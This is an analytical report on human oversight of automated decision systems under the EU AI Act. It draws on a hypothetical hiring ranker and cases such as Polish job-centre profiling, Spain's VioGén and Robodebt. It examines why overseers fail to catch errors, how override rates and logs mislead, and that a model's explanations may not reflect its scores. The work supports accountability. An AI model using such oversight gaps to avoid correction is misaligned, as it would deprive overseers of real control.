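Suppose the ranking tool wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A recruiter corrects one of these errors only by opening the application, noticing that the rejection is wrong and then overriding it:

Errors corrected = 50 × share reviewed × share of those noticed × share of those overridden

| Situation | Reviewed | Noticed | Overridden | Errors corrected |
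|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12 |
| The provider improves the interface | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | about 19 |
| The employer then halves the share reviewed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | about 10 |

The employer might halve the share of cases reviewed because the better screen seems to justify fewer hours. The recruiters then correct fewer errors than they did with the old screen, despite the provider's improvement. The shares multiply, so a very low value for any of them means few errors get corrected. If recruiters with the new screen and the original caseload become afraid to disagree and override only 20% of the errors they notice, they correct about five.

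Time limits both shares in the formula. Two recruiters with three hours each have 21.6 seconds per application if they open all 1,000, less than half of what participants had in the hiring experiment. They have 36 seconds if they open 600 and 72 if they open 300. Reviewing fewer applications could help recruiters notice more, but the formula leaves out this effect because it treats the shares as independent. The employer can avoid this trade-off only by paying for more hours or choosing more carefully what the recruiters read.

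Careful selection can help a lot, because the share reviewed is a share of the 50 wrong rejections, not of all 1,000 applications. If half of these errors are among the 100 applicants just below the cut-off, the recruiters can cover those 25 errors by reading only 100 applications, with more than three and a half minutes for each. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly recommends more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, but warns that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed, especially if the system performs badly for a particular group. For example, a tool that ranks people with career breaks far too low would put them well below the cut-off, so the recruiters should also read some applications chosen at random.

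Whether a recruiter notices a wrong score depends on the employer's rules as well as the tool's interface. A recruiter who may phone an applicant about a gap in a CV can learn something that isn't in the tool's data. If the employer allows only the tool's summary, the recruiter has little to check the score against.

The formula omits the errors recruiters introduce by wrongly overriding the tool. Suppose the tool treats the other 950 applicants correctly and the recruiters also open 60% of their applications, or 570. If they wrongly reverse the result for 2% of those, they create about 11 new errors, which nearly cancel out the 12 they corrected at the start. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes the risks that people introduce by intervening among those that oversight must reduce. The two kinds of error may not do equal harm. An unnecessary interview takes an hour of the employer's time, while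 a wrong rejection can deprive an applicant of a job. But when there are only ten interview slots, a weak candidate whom a recruiter moves up takes a place from someone else.

### What it costs to disagree

Recruiters have a reason to keep quiet about a hiring tool's errors even if nobody tells them to. If a recruiter interviews someone the tool rejected, and that person is hired and performs badly, everyone can see whose decision it was, but if the recruiter lets a good applicant stay rejected, the employer never finds out how that person would have done. A recruiter who wants to avoid blame will therefore accept the ranking, even with formal authority to override it. The EDPS describes the same hesitation among overseers who fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right.

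The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns employers against using overseers as scapegoats. If a controller monitoring a system misses a critical alert, the EDPS would first ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. A recruiter who expects blame both for overriding a score and for failing to override one may do whatever is quicker.

Software can make it quicker to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called IPIC to recommend the next step in immigration cases. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. In a reply quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office says staff are free to accept or reject recommendations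 and have no targets for either. This answers only part of the criticism, because Privacy International also mentions casework backlogs and punishing targets. A target for the total number of cases would favour acceptance if rejection takes longer. The uneven demand for explanations is a design fault, but we can't tell from these rules whether officials actually rubber-stamp the recommendations.

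In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, management incentives worked against careful oversight. The system compared tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that they had the power and understanding to override the system in theory, but many processed notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Both design and use were at fault, since the system generated unsound notices and the targets encouraged staff to let them through.

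The EU's Platform Work Directive deals with staffing and the protection of overseers more directly than the AI Act does. It covers digital labour platforms, such as companies that assign delivery or taxi jobs through an app. Article 10(2) requires these platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight of automated decisions that affect their workers. It also protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing this job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

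Article 26(2) of the AI Act contains neither rule. An ordinary employer with a ranking tool is outside the directive, so its recruiters would have to rely on general employment law or a collective agreement for such protection. Even the directive would be hard to use against a manager who never punishes an override but shows disapproval of each one.

### Job centres in Poland

The most detailed figures on overrides come from Poland, where job centres used a profiling system between 2014 and 2019. The software assigned each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. They had no right of appeal, so their main protection was the counsellor's power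 to change the profile.

Counsellors changed the system's result in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The commonly reported rate of about 0.6% is therefore correct for the system's early period. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a less precise figure of "below 4 per cent", which probably includes later data. Overrides were rare by either figure, but 49.3% of counsellors had made at least one, so many of them knew how to do it.

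Counsellors had good reasons not to change profiles often. They had to type a justification for each change, and a green on-screen warning reminded them that the system registered every one. The ministry could inspect these records. In 2014, the average was 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in December of that year the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Counsellors often held interviews in shared offices, where people may not want to talk about an illness or a debt. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

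Counsellors rarely overrode the software, but this did not mean that they agreed with it. *Poland*, an article published by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The article attributes the low override rate mostly to a lack of time, but also to fear of repercussions if somebody later questioned a decision.

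The official rate also missed some of the disagreement. Counsellors could influence a profile by choosing which answers to enter, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. This could hurt the people concerned. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors responded by making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated. They were using their own judgement, but they shut homeless people out of most of the help available.

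Both the formula's design and its use were at fault. The law called for help appropriate to each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur show that the ministry tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. It later quietly changed the shares to 70% and 15%. Even with an hour for each interview, a counsellor would have struggled to tell when the formula was wrong, because the ministry had not built it to measure need. Caseloads, monitoring and managers also discouraged counsellors from correcting even the results they could see were unsuitable.

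*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, sorts the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Only technology is clearly within a software provider's control. The Polish algorithm was a simple set of scoring rules and might not count as AI under the Act, but a more advanced model would not have given counsellors more time or made their managers less nervous.

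Poland abandoned profiling after its Constitutional Tribunal found in 2018 that the rules on personal data should have been in a statute. The Tribunal did not base its ruling on whether counsellors could oversee the system.

### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. The score determines how much police protection she gets. Officers can raise it, but they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by the Eticas Foundation. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Spanish officials still gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024),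 which carries a New York Times investigation.

The investigation gives reasons to doubt that the scores are nearly always right, as they would need to be to justify a 95% acceptance rate. In a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. About 8% of all women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score later reported further harm.

These figures don't show how many scores the officers should have raised. The judicial review started from women who had died, so it leaves out the many low scores that were not followed by an attack. Some of the women who suffered further harm may also have been scored reasonably, since some women at low risk are still attacked. Judging the officers would require knowing what else was in each file and whether it pointed to more danger than the score did.

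The design was probably at fault too. Eticas Foundation found that the system gave only as many "extreme" scores as the police could afford to act on. If so, an officer who raised a score was asking for protection that the police had no money to provide, and more training in critical thinking would not have changed that. Officers' use of the system was also at fault, to the extent that they accepted scores as a matter of routine.

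Spain has since revised VioGén. According to StopVAW's *Spain* (2025), the new version no longer classifies anyone as at "no risk" and requires more detailed information from the police. The "no risk" label could have falsely reassured officers. Providing the extra information takes time, so the value of that requirement depends partly on whether police forces give officers that time.

### Workers who kept their own judgement

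Child welfare caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, were much less inclined to follow algorithmic risk scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions about whether to intervene in a family. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones, but they were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they argued that it gave too much weight to past events and certain risk factors and did not account for context. Eiermann and colleagues did not find that caseworkers opposed the tool on principle.

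Oversight worked here in one important sense, because the caseworkers formed their own view and could explain where it differed from the score. The setting probably helped, since they discussed cases with colleagues and knew things about the families that the algorithm did not, whereas a Polish counsellor had five minutes and a form. However, the study does not isolate the effect of either condition. Independent judgement can also be wrong, and a caseworker who explains away a correct warning can sound as thoughtful as one who spots a false alarm. The transcripts show no obvious fault in how staff used the tool. The caseworkers said that its weaknesses were in the design and that they compensated for them.

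*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) comes closer to showing a benefit for families. It describes a simple, well-designed tool, built around caseworkers' own decisions, that led to better outcomes, but the agency also had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. Other algorithms created extra work for caseworkers, who had to repair disrupted procedures while short of time. An employer that buys a ranking tool to save money on recruiters may be unwilling to spend the savings on oversight.

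The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a September report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had lost their jobs for getting AI to do the grading. McClune plausibly blames the volume of work, though the contractors may have had other motives, such as earning more per hour. They were training a model, so they were not overseers in the AI Act's sense, but a recruiter with 250 applications a day could just as easily paste them into a chatbot. This practice is hard to detect from outside, because a log of the resulting decisions could look like that of a diligent reviewer.

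### How to read an override rate

In the invented example, the recruiters initially correct 12 errors in 1,000 applications, an override rate of 1.2%. Recruiters who made no mistakes would correct all 50 errors, a rate of 5%. If a better tool wrongly rejected only five people, they would override only 0.5% of its results, which is below the Polish rate. A low override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether oversight is good or bad.

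The override rate can also rise while the results get worse. If the recruiters correct 12 errors and create 11 new ones, the rate nearly doubles to 2.3%, but applicants as a group face only one fewer error than they would with no review.

An override rate becomes informative once somebody has a separate estimate of the tool's errors, because each override corrects at most one error. The recruiters who changed the ranking four times in 30,000 applications therefore corrected at most four errors. If the tool wrongly rejected 5% of applicants, it made 1,500 errors, and nearly all of them went uncorrected. If it wrongly rejected only five people, the recruiters may have corrected four of the five errors. Their employer could estimate the error rate by having experienced recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. Even this would have been difficult in Poland, where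 nobody had defined a correct profile.

Comparisons within an organisation can also help. If two teams handle similar applications but one overrides 6% of rankings and the other none, the difference is more likely to come from the managers or the workload than from the tool. An employer could also check whether overrides fall late in the day or just before a deadline, and whether they benefit some groups of applicants more than others. To find workarounds like those in Poland, it would have to watch people work. Wilson and colleagues, who criticise vague claims about a "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing*, propose combining surveys of how often people override AI with close observation of how they make decisions day to day.

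The worst use of an override rate would be as a target. Recruiters who must override 5% of rankings will do so, most easily by swapping applicants whose scores are almost equal.

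## Testing oversight before sale and in use

An employer can at least count how often its recruiters overrule the ranking. The software firm must show that its tool complies with Article 14 before it sells the first copy, when it doesn't yet have such figures.

### How a provider shows compliance

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, names a quality management system and a conformity assessment as two means of ensuring that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. When a provider assesses its own system under Article 43, it checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets each requirement, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. The provider of a biometric system may assess it this way only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can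 adopt in their place; otherwise it must involve an outside body in the assessment.

The technical documentation is therefore the main evidence, and the firm writes it. Annex IV requires it to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14 and signed, dated test reports. AESIA suggests adding manuals that describe how to halt the system and use its forced error mode. The firm could supply all of this without watching a recruiter use the tool.

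Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14, so an authority could ask a firm that sells recruitment software what threshold it set for oversight. The threshold might be, for example, that trained recruiters find at least eight in ten planted errors. Even if Article 14 only requires the firm to enable oversight, the firm needs to test the system with recruiters. It can check without them that the override button works, but it can't know whether its screen enables recruiters to interpret a score until some have tried.

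### The draft standard and the missing guidelines

A harmonised standard would give the firm a recognised way to settle such questions. CEN has a draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is not sector-specific, so the same text has to cover both a hiring tool and an insulin pump. The drafters had earlier planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, and AESIA's guide still referred to that document in December 2025.

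Some headings in CEN's table of contents follow Article 14 closely. There is one each for the functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, and one called "Safe state transition", which corresponds to the stop button. Other headings concern matters that Article 14 does not mention by name:

- the timeframe for a reaction;
- overload and conflict;
- cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time;
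- the review of oversight assignments.

The draft also has headings on when a provider may leave a measure to the deployer and on limits to the residual risk. It has two headings on automation bias, one for awareness and one for testing. The testing heading is promising because Laux and Ruschemeier feared that providers would merely tell people that the bias exists. But the heading alone does not specify whether every provider must run a test, who should take part, or what result counts as a pass.

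The draft is not yet a standard. DIN, CEN's German member, lists the draft's public enquiry in Germany as ending on 7 October 2026. Two weeks later, the quality management standard was still the only finished one, according to the European Parliament.

The next steps could be quick because CEN and CENELEC, its sister body for electrical standards, adopted a temporary shortcut for AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If the enquiry has a positive outcome, they skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. If they use the shortcut here, a weakness pointed out in October could remain in the first edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November a request for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

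A published standard would give the firm a presumption of compliance only after the standard is cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the published standard and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the law. The presumption would cover the firm's product but not the employer's choice of recruiters under Article 26(2).

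An international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was at the committee-draft stage in 2025. It would create a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

The Commission's guidelines could fill some of the gap. Its plan for 2026, as listed by the European Office of Cyprus, included guidelines on the high-risk requirements as well as the set on the obligations of providers and deployers. Neither set seems to have appeared by late November.

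The Commission has published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

### Checklists and experiments

Without a standard, the firm has to choose its own method. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range from simple checklists to experiments with real overseers. A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the system has a stop button or the overseer has had adequate training. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that should be overridden.

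For the ranking tool, the two methods could establish different things about each ability in Article 14(4):

| Ability | What a checklist can establish | What takes a test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | The instructions list the tool's known weaknesses. | Recruiters notice when the tool starts to underrate foreign degrees. |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Recruiters have taken a course on it. | Recruiters recognise a good applicant with a bad score. |
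| Interpret the output | The screen explains the score. | Recruiters don't mistake a score of 82 for an 82% chance of success. |
| Overrule the output | The override works and survives a recalculation. | Recruiters use it on wrong scores and leave the right ones alone. |
| Intervene or stop | The stop button halts the tool without losing applications. | Recruiters realise in time that they should press it. |

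A small firm can complete a checklist without hiring a psychologist. But Langer and colleagues point out that one could always add more specific items, for instance on an overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often to repeat the checklist, or whether evidence of a problem should trigger a repeat. The greatest risk is that a provider ticks every item and assumes that oversight works.

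Experiments provide direct evidence and let a firm compare two designs before choosing one. But they require people who know how to plan and interpret them. One experiment is rarely enough for a reliable conclusion, and its results may not carry over to another setting. The firm may need to test again after a software update or a change of staff.

Deciding what the right answer is is also difficult. The firm can easily plant an error by giving a qualified nurse the score of an unqualified one. An unfair ranking is harder to plant, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. Two experts might disagree about whether the recruiter should have intervened, and the experiment cannot settle their disagreement.

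Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist's results are not clear enough. This condition seems too narrow, because a checklist can give a clear but misleading result. The checklist will show nothing unusual if all the recruiters have attended the course but none can spot a wrong score. It would be better to choose the method by the type of claim. A technician can check that the stop button works, but any claim about what people notice or understand needs a test with people.

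Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always explain afterwards why its oversight was the best possible. Setting a threshold before the test makes this harder, because a firm that aimed for eight in ten and achieved five has to change the screen or explain why it lowered its target.

### Why a good test result may not hold at work

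In a hypothetical test, the software firm trains 30 recruiters for a day, gives them six minutes per application and finds that they catch 80% of the planted errors. An employer then buys the tool and gives its own recruiters two minutes per application. The test result was correct for recruiters who had six minutes, but it does not apply to recruiters who have only two.

The test differs from workplace use in more than time. The firm chose the participants and paid them to concentrate, and they knew it was a test. No manager was waiting for a shortlist. The test lasted a day, whereas an employee may use the tool for two years and through several updates. An employer whose recruiters are more experienced than the participants could therefore still get worse results.

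The firm can reduce this problem by testing under worse conditions. If recruiters catch 80% of errors when given six minutes, 65% when given four and 40% when given two, the firm can state those results in the instructions and set four minutes as the minimum. Employers can then plan around that limit, and an employer that allows only two minutes is using the tool contrary to its instructions. Article 9 supports such tests because it requires providers to consider the training they can expect deployers to have and the context in which deployers will presumably use the system. A provider that knows its customers buy the tool to save time cannot reasonably assume that recruiters will be unhurried.

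The employer can also test the tool before relying on it. AESIA expects deployers to run acceptance tests to check that a system supports the Act's requirements in their own business process. An employer could have its own recruiters use the tool at their normal pace on applications from a past vacancy. The recruiters would still know it was a test, but it would at least involve the right people and workload.

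### Planting errors

In AESIA's forced error mode, the system makes deliberate mistakes. AESIA gives the example of an insulin pump that proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. A recruiter would similarly have to find the nurse the system underrated, reject the score and move the application up.

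The guide recommends this mode only for test environments, including training, because using it in live operation could lead to a real mistake. Even if the errors involved only fictitious applicants, one added to a real vacancy could take a real applicant's interview slot before anyone removed it. AESIA's limit is sensible, but one drawback is that recruiters in a training session know errors are coming and are probably more alert than during ordinary work.

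Repeating the exercise makes it more informative. AESIA advises paying special attention to training and evaluation when a new version of the data or the model comes into use. The recruiters may have learned to distrust the old version's scores for candidates with career breaks but know nothing about the new version's weaknesses. The exercise should also include plenty of correct scores, or a recruiter who rejects every score will get full marks.

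### Reviewing a sample

Reviewing real decisions a second time avoids the artificial setting of a test. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 get an interview and 900 are rejected. A second recruiter reads 60 of the rejected applications, chosen at random, without seeing the system's scores or the first recruiter's decisions, and finds that three of those applicants deserved an interview.

Estimated wrong rejections = 900 × 3/60 = 45

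A sample of sixty applications is small, so this estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to about 120. At six minutes per application, the review takes six hours. Reading four times as many would take 24 hours and roughly halve the uncertainty.

An error-free sample lets the employer conclude that the process is not failing on a massive scale, but not that it treats everyone correctly. If 43 of the 900 rejections were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still miss all of them about one time in 20. The employer can combine the results of several samples as long as neither the tool nor the working conditions have changed much in between.

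The review measures the tool and the recruiters together. To tell their effects apart, the employer needs to know whether anyone opened the three applications the first time. If nobody did, the recruiters may need more time or a better way to choose what they read. If someone opened all three and left the rejections in place, that person may have missed the errors or been afraid to correct them. The second recruiter can be wrong too, so a third person should check the disagreements without knowing who made which decision.

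### Comparing overrides with outcomes

AESIA recommends that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. An employer can then check what happened after each override. If a recruiter moves up an applicant the tool ranked 180th, and the applicant does well at the interview, the override was probably right.

In hiring, an employer can make this comparison only for the applicants it interviews. When a recruiter turns down someone the tool ranked highly, there is no interview to show whether the tool was right. A bank has the same difficulty with loans, because it can see who repays only among the people it lent to. Medicine is often easier, since a later test may reveal the correct diagnosis whatever the doctor decided. An employer could get the missing information by interviewing a few rejected applicants at random, but this would use up interview slots.

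The outcome also has to be assessed independently of the score. If interviewers see the ranking, they may rate the top candidates more generously, which will make the tool seem more accurate than it is.

### Recording what the overseer saw

A log entry such as "14:32, recruiter approved ranking" is weak evidence of oversight. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, Phiri (2026) asks what an organisation could demonstrate six months after a doctor overrode an AI recommendation. Phiri's list covers what the doctor saw, the confidence score, the model version, the other information available and whether intervention was possible at that moment. Another participant, Priem, adds that nobody can reconstruct some of these facts later if the system did not capture them at the time.

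Suppose the hiring tool automatically sends rejection emails at 14:30. A recruiter who reviews the list two minutes later can still click "override", and the log will record an intervention, but the applicants have already received their rejections. Only a record that links the time of the review to the time of the email would reveal the problem.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a bare log of an AI agent's actions cannot show whether a person could have intervened. That depends on whether the person had the authority and enough time to act when the decision was made. The log records neither, so analysing it further or making it tamper-proof does not help. Janssen concludes that the record must identify events in legally relevant terms and include the relations between them, such as who had authority at the time.

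This condition is necessary, but Janssen does not claim it is sufficient. A complete record can be false, and an overseer with time and authority can still decide badly. The criterion also applies only to facts about particular events, not to questions such as whether the tool discriminates across thousands of applicants. Janssen plans to test the idea by giving three groups of experts different kinds of records about the same cases, but has not yet reported results. Even without those results, the reasoning is convincing for the rejection emails.

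The forum participants disagree about how much software could do here. Wehrung expects AI-based monitoring agents to capture the context of decisions and check that intervention was possible, because people could not do this by hand on a large scale. Shiraki accepts that such agents will be useful but argues that they cannot supply the overseer's reasons if nobody recorded them. Both seem right, since a system can automatically store the screen, the score and the time, but only the recruiter knows why an applicant moved up. Asking for reasons in every case would add work and could discourage overrides, so an employer might ask for them in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides.

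Even a record of the full screen cannot show what a recruiter was thinking. If an application stayed open for four minutes, the recruiter may have read it carefully or may have been on the phone. The record is strongest as evidence that oversight did not happen. If 200 applications were never opened, for example, nobody read them in the tool.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

These checks are mostly voluntary, and the Act lets an employer use the tool without showing that its recruiters catch the tool's errors. Ben Green reviewed oversight policies and found that they assumed people were able to do the oversight expected of them. He proposed reversing the burden of proof for governments, so that an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt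 the system.

A requirement to test oversight beforehand might have made a difference in the Polish job centres. The ministry would have had to show that counsellors, in interviews of about five minutes, could recognise and correct an unsuitable profile. It would have struggled to do so because it had never defined what a correct profile was.

Johann Laux's 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust" starts from a similar doubt about overseers. Laux borrows from democratic government, which does not rely on officials being wise and honest, and proposes that institutions plan for overseers' mistakes. For example, institutions would have to justify their arrangements, renew overseers' mandates periodically and involve more than one person in decisions. Green's proposal mainly concerns the decision to adopt a system, whereas Laux's safeguards would still apply once people are using it. An employer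 could adopt a modest version of both by testing its recruiters before introducing the ranking tool and making the tool's continued use depend on regular samples.

Cost is a serious objection to testing. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about compliance burdens small businesses most and could keep them from using AI, and experiments would add to their expenses. To avoid the waste of every employer repeating the same study of the same screen, the software firm can test the design once and spread the cost over its customers, leaving each employer to check its own workload and staff. Testing should also be less demanding when fewer people are affected. An employer with 20 applicants a year does not need a sampling plan, because a recruiter can read all 20 applications.

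The objection about staff surveillance is harder to answer, because a detailed record of oversight also documents an employee's working day, including how long each application stayed open and how often the employee disagreed with the tool. Recruiters who expect their manager to read the record may leave applications open to look thorough, or avoid unusual decisions. The warning on Polish counsellors' screens may have had a similar effect.

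Reporting results by team would protect individuals in a large department, but with only two recruiters, everyone would know whose figures they were. The employer also cannot delete the individual records, because a rejected applicant's complaint may depend on what one recruiter saw on a particular day. A reasonable compromise would be to withhold those records from line managers, exclude them from performance reviews, and open them only for a complaint, an incident or a request from an authority. The employer could agree these limits with the works council before it switches on the logging.

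## General-purpose models and AI agents

Even good test results for the software firm's ranking tool can become outdated if another company changes the language model inside it. Suppose the firm pays a model provider for access over the internet instead of training its own model. It sends the model each CV with the job description and turns the answers into the ranking that recruiters see. Three companies then influence that ranking, and the Act gives them different duties.

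| Company | Role | Main duties that affect oversight | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Supplies the general-purpose model | Document the model for companies that build on it, and agree in writing what help the software firm gets | The recruiters' screen and workload |
| Software firm | Provider of the ranking tool | Everything in Article 14, plus the instructions for use | How the model works inside and when it changes |
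| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions and assign suitable overseers | The model and most of the screen |

Article 14 applies to the tool, not the model, so the software firm is responsible for the whole tool's compliance, including the part it did not build. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company that supplies both the model and the tool has both sets of duties.

### What the model provider must document

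Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give up-to-date documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It has to give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits and enable them to comply with the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it suits;
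- the acceptable use policy;
- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate the model;
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training data.

Model providers have had to provide this documentation since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market at that date.

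The Annex XII items would help an engineer connect the model but would be of little use in designing the recruiters' screen. None of them covers how often the model misreads a CV or whether it rates men and women differently. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that these detailed items do not explicitly address bias, and considers the Act's disclosure rules too limited to support hands-on oversight of AI agents. It also acknowledges that the general requirement to enable compliance arguably obliges model providers to assess and share some information about unfair outcomes.

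The general requirement should help the software firm, because Article 14 is one of the firm's duties. A model provider that knows its model underrates foreign qualifications would struggle to justify leaving this out of its documentation. But the provider writes one set of documents for many customers, most of whom do not make hiring tools, and it may protect its trade secrets. A firm that considers the documentation inadequate can complain to the AI Office.

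### Building oversight around someone else's model

Punzi and colleagues chose the hardest case for their checklist, a recruitment system that uses another company's model at several stages without further training. The system extracts facts from the CV and the job description, converts them into numbers it can compare, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist. The recruiters make the final decision.

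An error at the first stage reaches the recruiters as a low score. For example, the model might misread a two-column CV and miss the applicant's nursing licence. The score would then be right for someone without one, and an explanation of the score would not reveal the mistake unless it mentioned the missing licence. The software firm could deal with this by showing the extracted facts beside the original CV, which requires no information from the model provider.

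The firm can also choose a simpler method for some stages. Punzi and colleagues describe older tools that compare weighted keywords. These tools are comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning, so they might not recognise that a "ward sister" is a nurse. A firm could let the language model extract the facts and then calculate the score with a formula that recruiters can read. Open models, which anyone can download, only partly solve the problem, because a firm can have the model file and still not know why a particular CV received a low score.

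The firm can learn a lot about a closed model by testing it from the outside. For example, it can submit the same CV under different names, or delete one fact and see whether the score changes. If the model's explanation cites an applicant's four years on a hospital ward as a strength, but the score is the same without them, the firm has reason to distrust the model's explanations. *Regulating AI Agents* claims that providers can hardly fulfil Article 14 without meaningful insight into the model, but this seems too strong for a ranking tool, given what such tests can reveal. Outside tests are much less useful for finding rare errors that nobody thought to test for, and they cannot show what the model provider will change next.

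Punzi and colleagues warn that missing information may leave the software firm unable to gather evidence of compliance. The employer may then struggle to oversee the tool, and applicants bear the consequences. Punzi and colleagues reason about an abstract system, so their analysis does not show how often these problems occur in real products.

### When the model changes

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a vendor that replaces the model in its recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The tool needs a new conformity assessment if the replacement is a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's assessed purpose.

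Replacing a model with a more accurate one can still make oversight worse. Suppose a hiring tool's instructions tell recruiters to ignore score differences of under five points and to read every application with a long career break. The new model handles career breaks well but underrates people who have changed profession, and its scores vary by up to ten points for no good reason. Recruiters who follow the instructions would then check the wrong applications and trust meaningless differences.

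The firm should therefore rerun a fixed set of applications before it switches models, and rewrite the instructions if the weaknesses have changed. It can also keep using the old version until the model provider withdraws it, but then the firm has to switch even if it has not finished testing.

Providers could reduce the number of later conformity assessments by planning for new versions in the first one. Schnurr calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice for providers. But a statement that the provider "may adopt newer models" should not be enough, because it can hardly claim to have assessed a model that did not exist yet. A more credible plan would set limits, such as a maximum change in accuracy for any group of applicants, and require a test with recruiters before each switch to a new model.

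Schnurr cites the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, under which manufacturers can reuse tests and documents in a new assessment for aspects that a modification does not affect. The firm could probably reuse its test of the stop button, but not its test of whether recruiters notice bad scores.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this duty covers anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for use in the high-risk system. The help must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

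The agreement can cover a single product, so it can be much more specific than the documentation under Article 53. For the ranking tool, it could require the model provider to give several months' notice before withdrawing a version, provide early access to the next version for testing, and help trace the cause of a biased ranking. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 25, so the software firm cannot rely on it for the ranking tool before December 2027.

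Article 25(4) does not oblige a model provider to accept every customer, so a small firm may have to take standard terms or find another model. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but using them would be voluntary. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if they consider the duty uncertain or excessive. Schnurr wrote the paper in a personal capacity, but it belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in light duties for suppliers. The concern is still plausible, because a model provider with millions of customers may not want to negotiate over one hiring tool.

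The article exempts tools, services, processes and components that third parties make publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Someone who publishes a CV-reading program under such a licence therefore does not need an agreement with every hiring firm that uses it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

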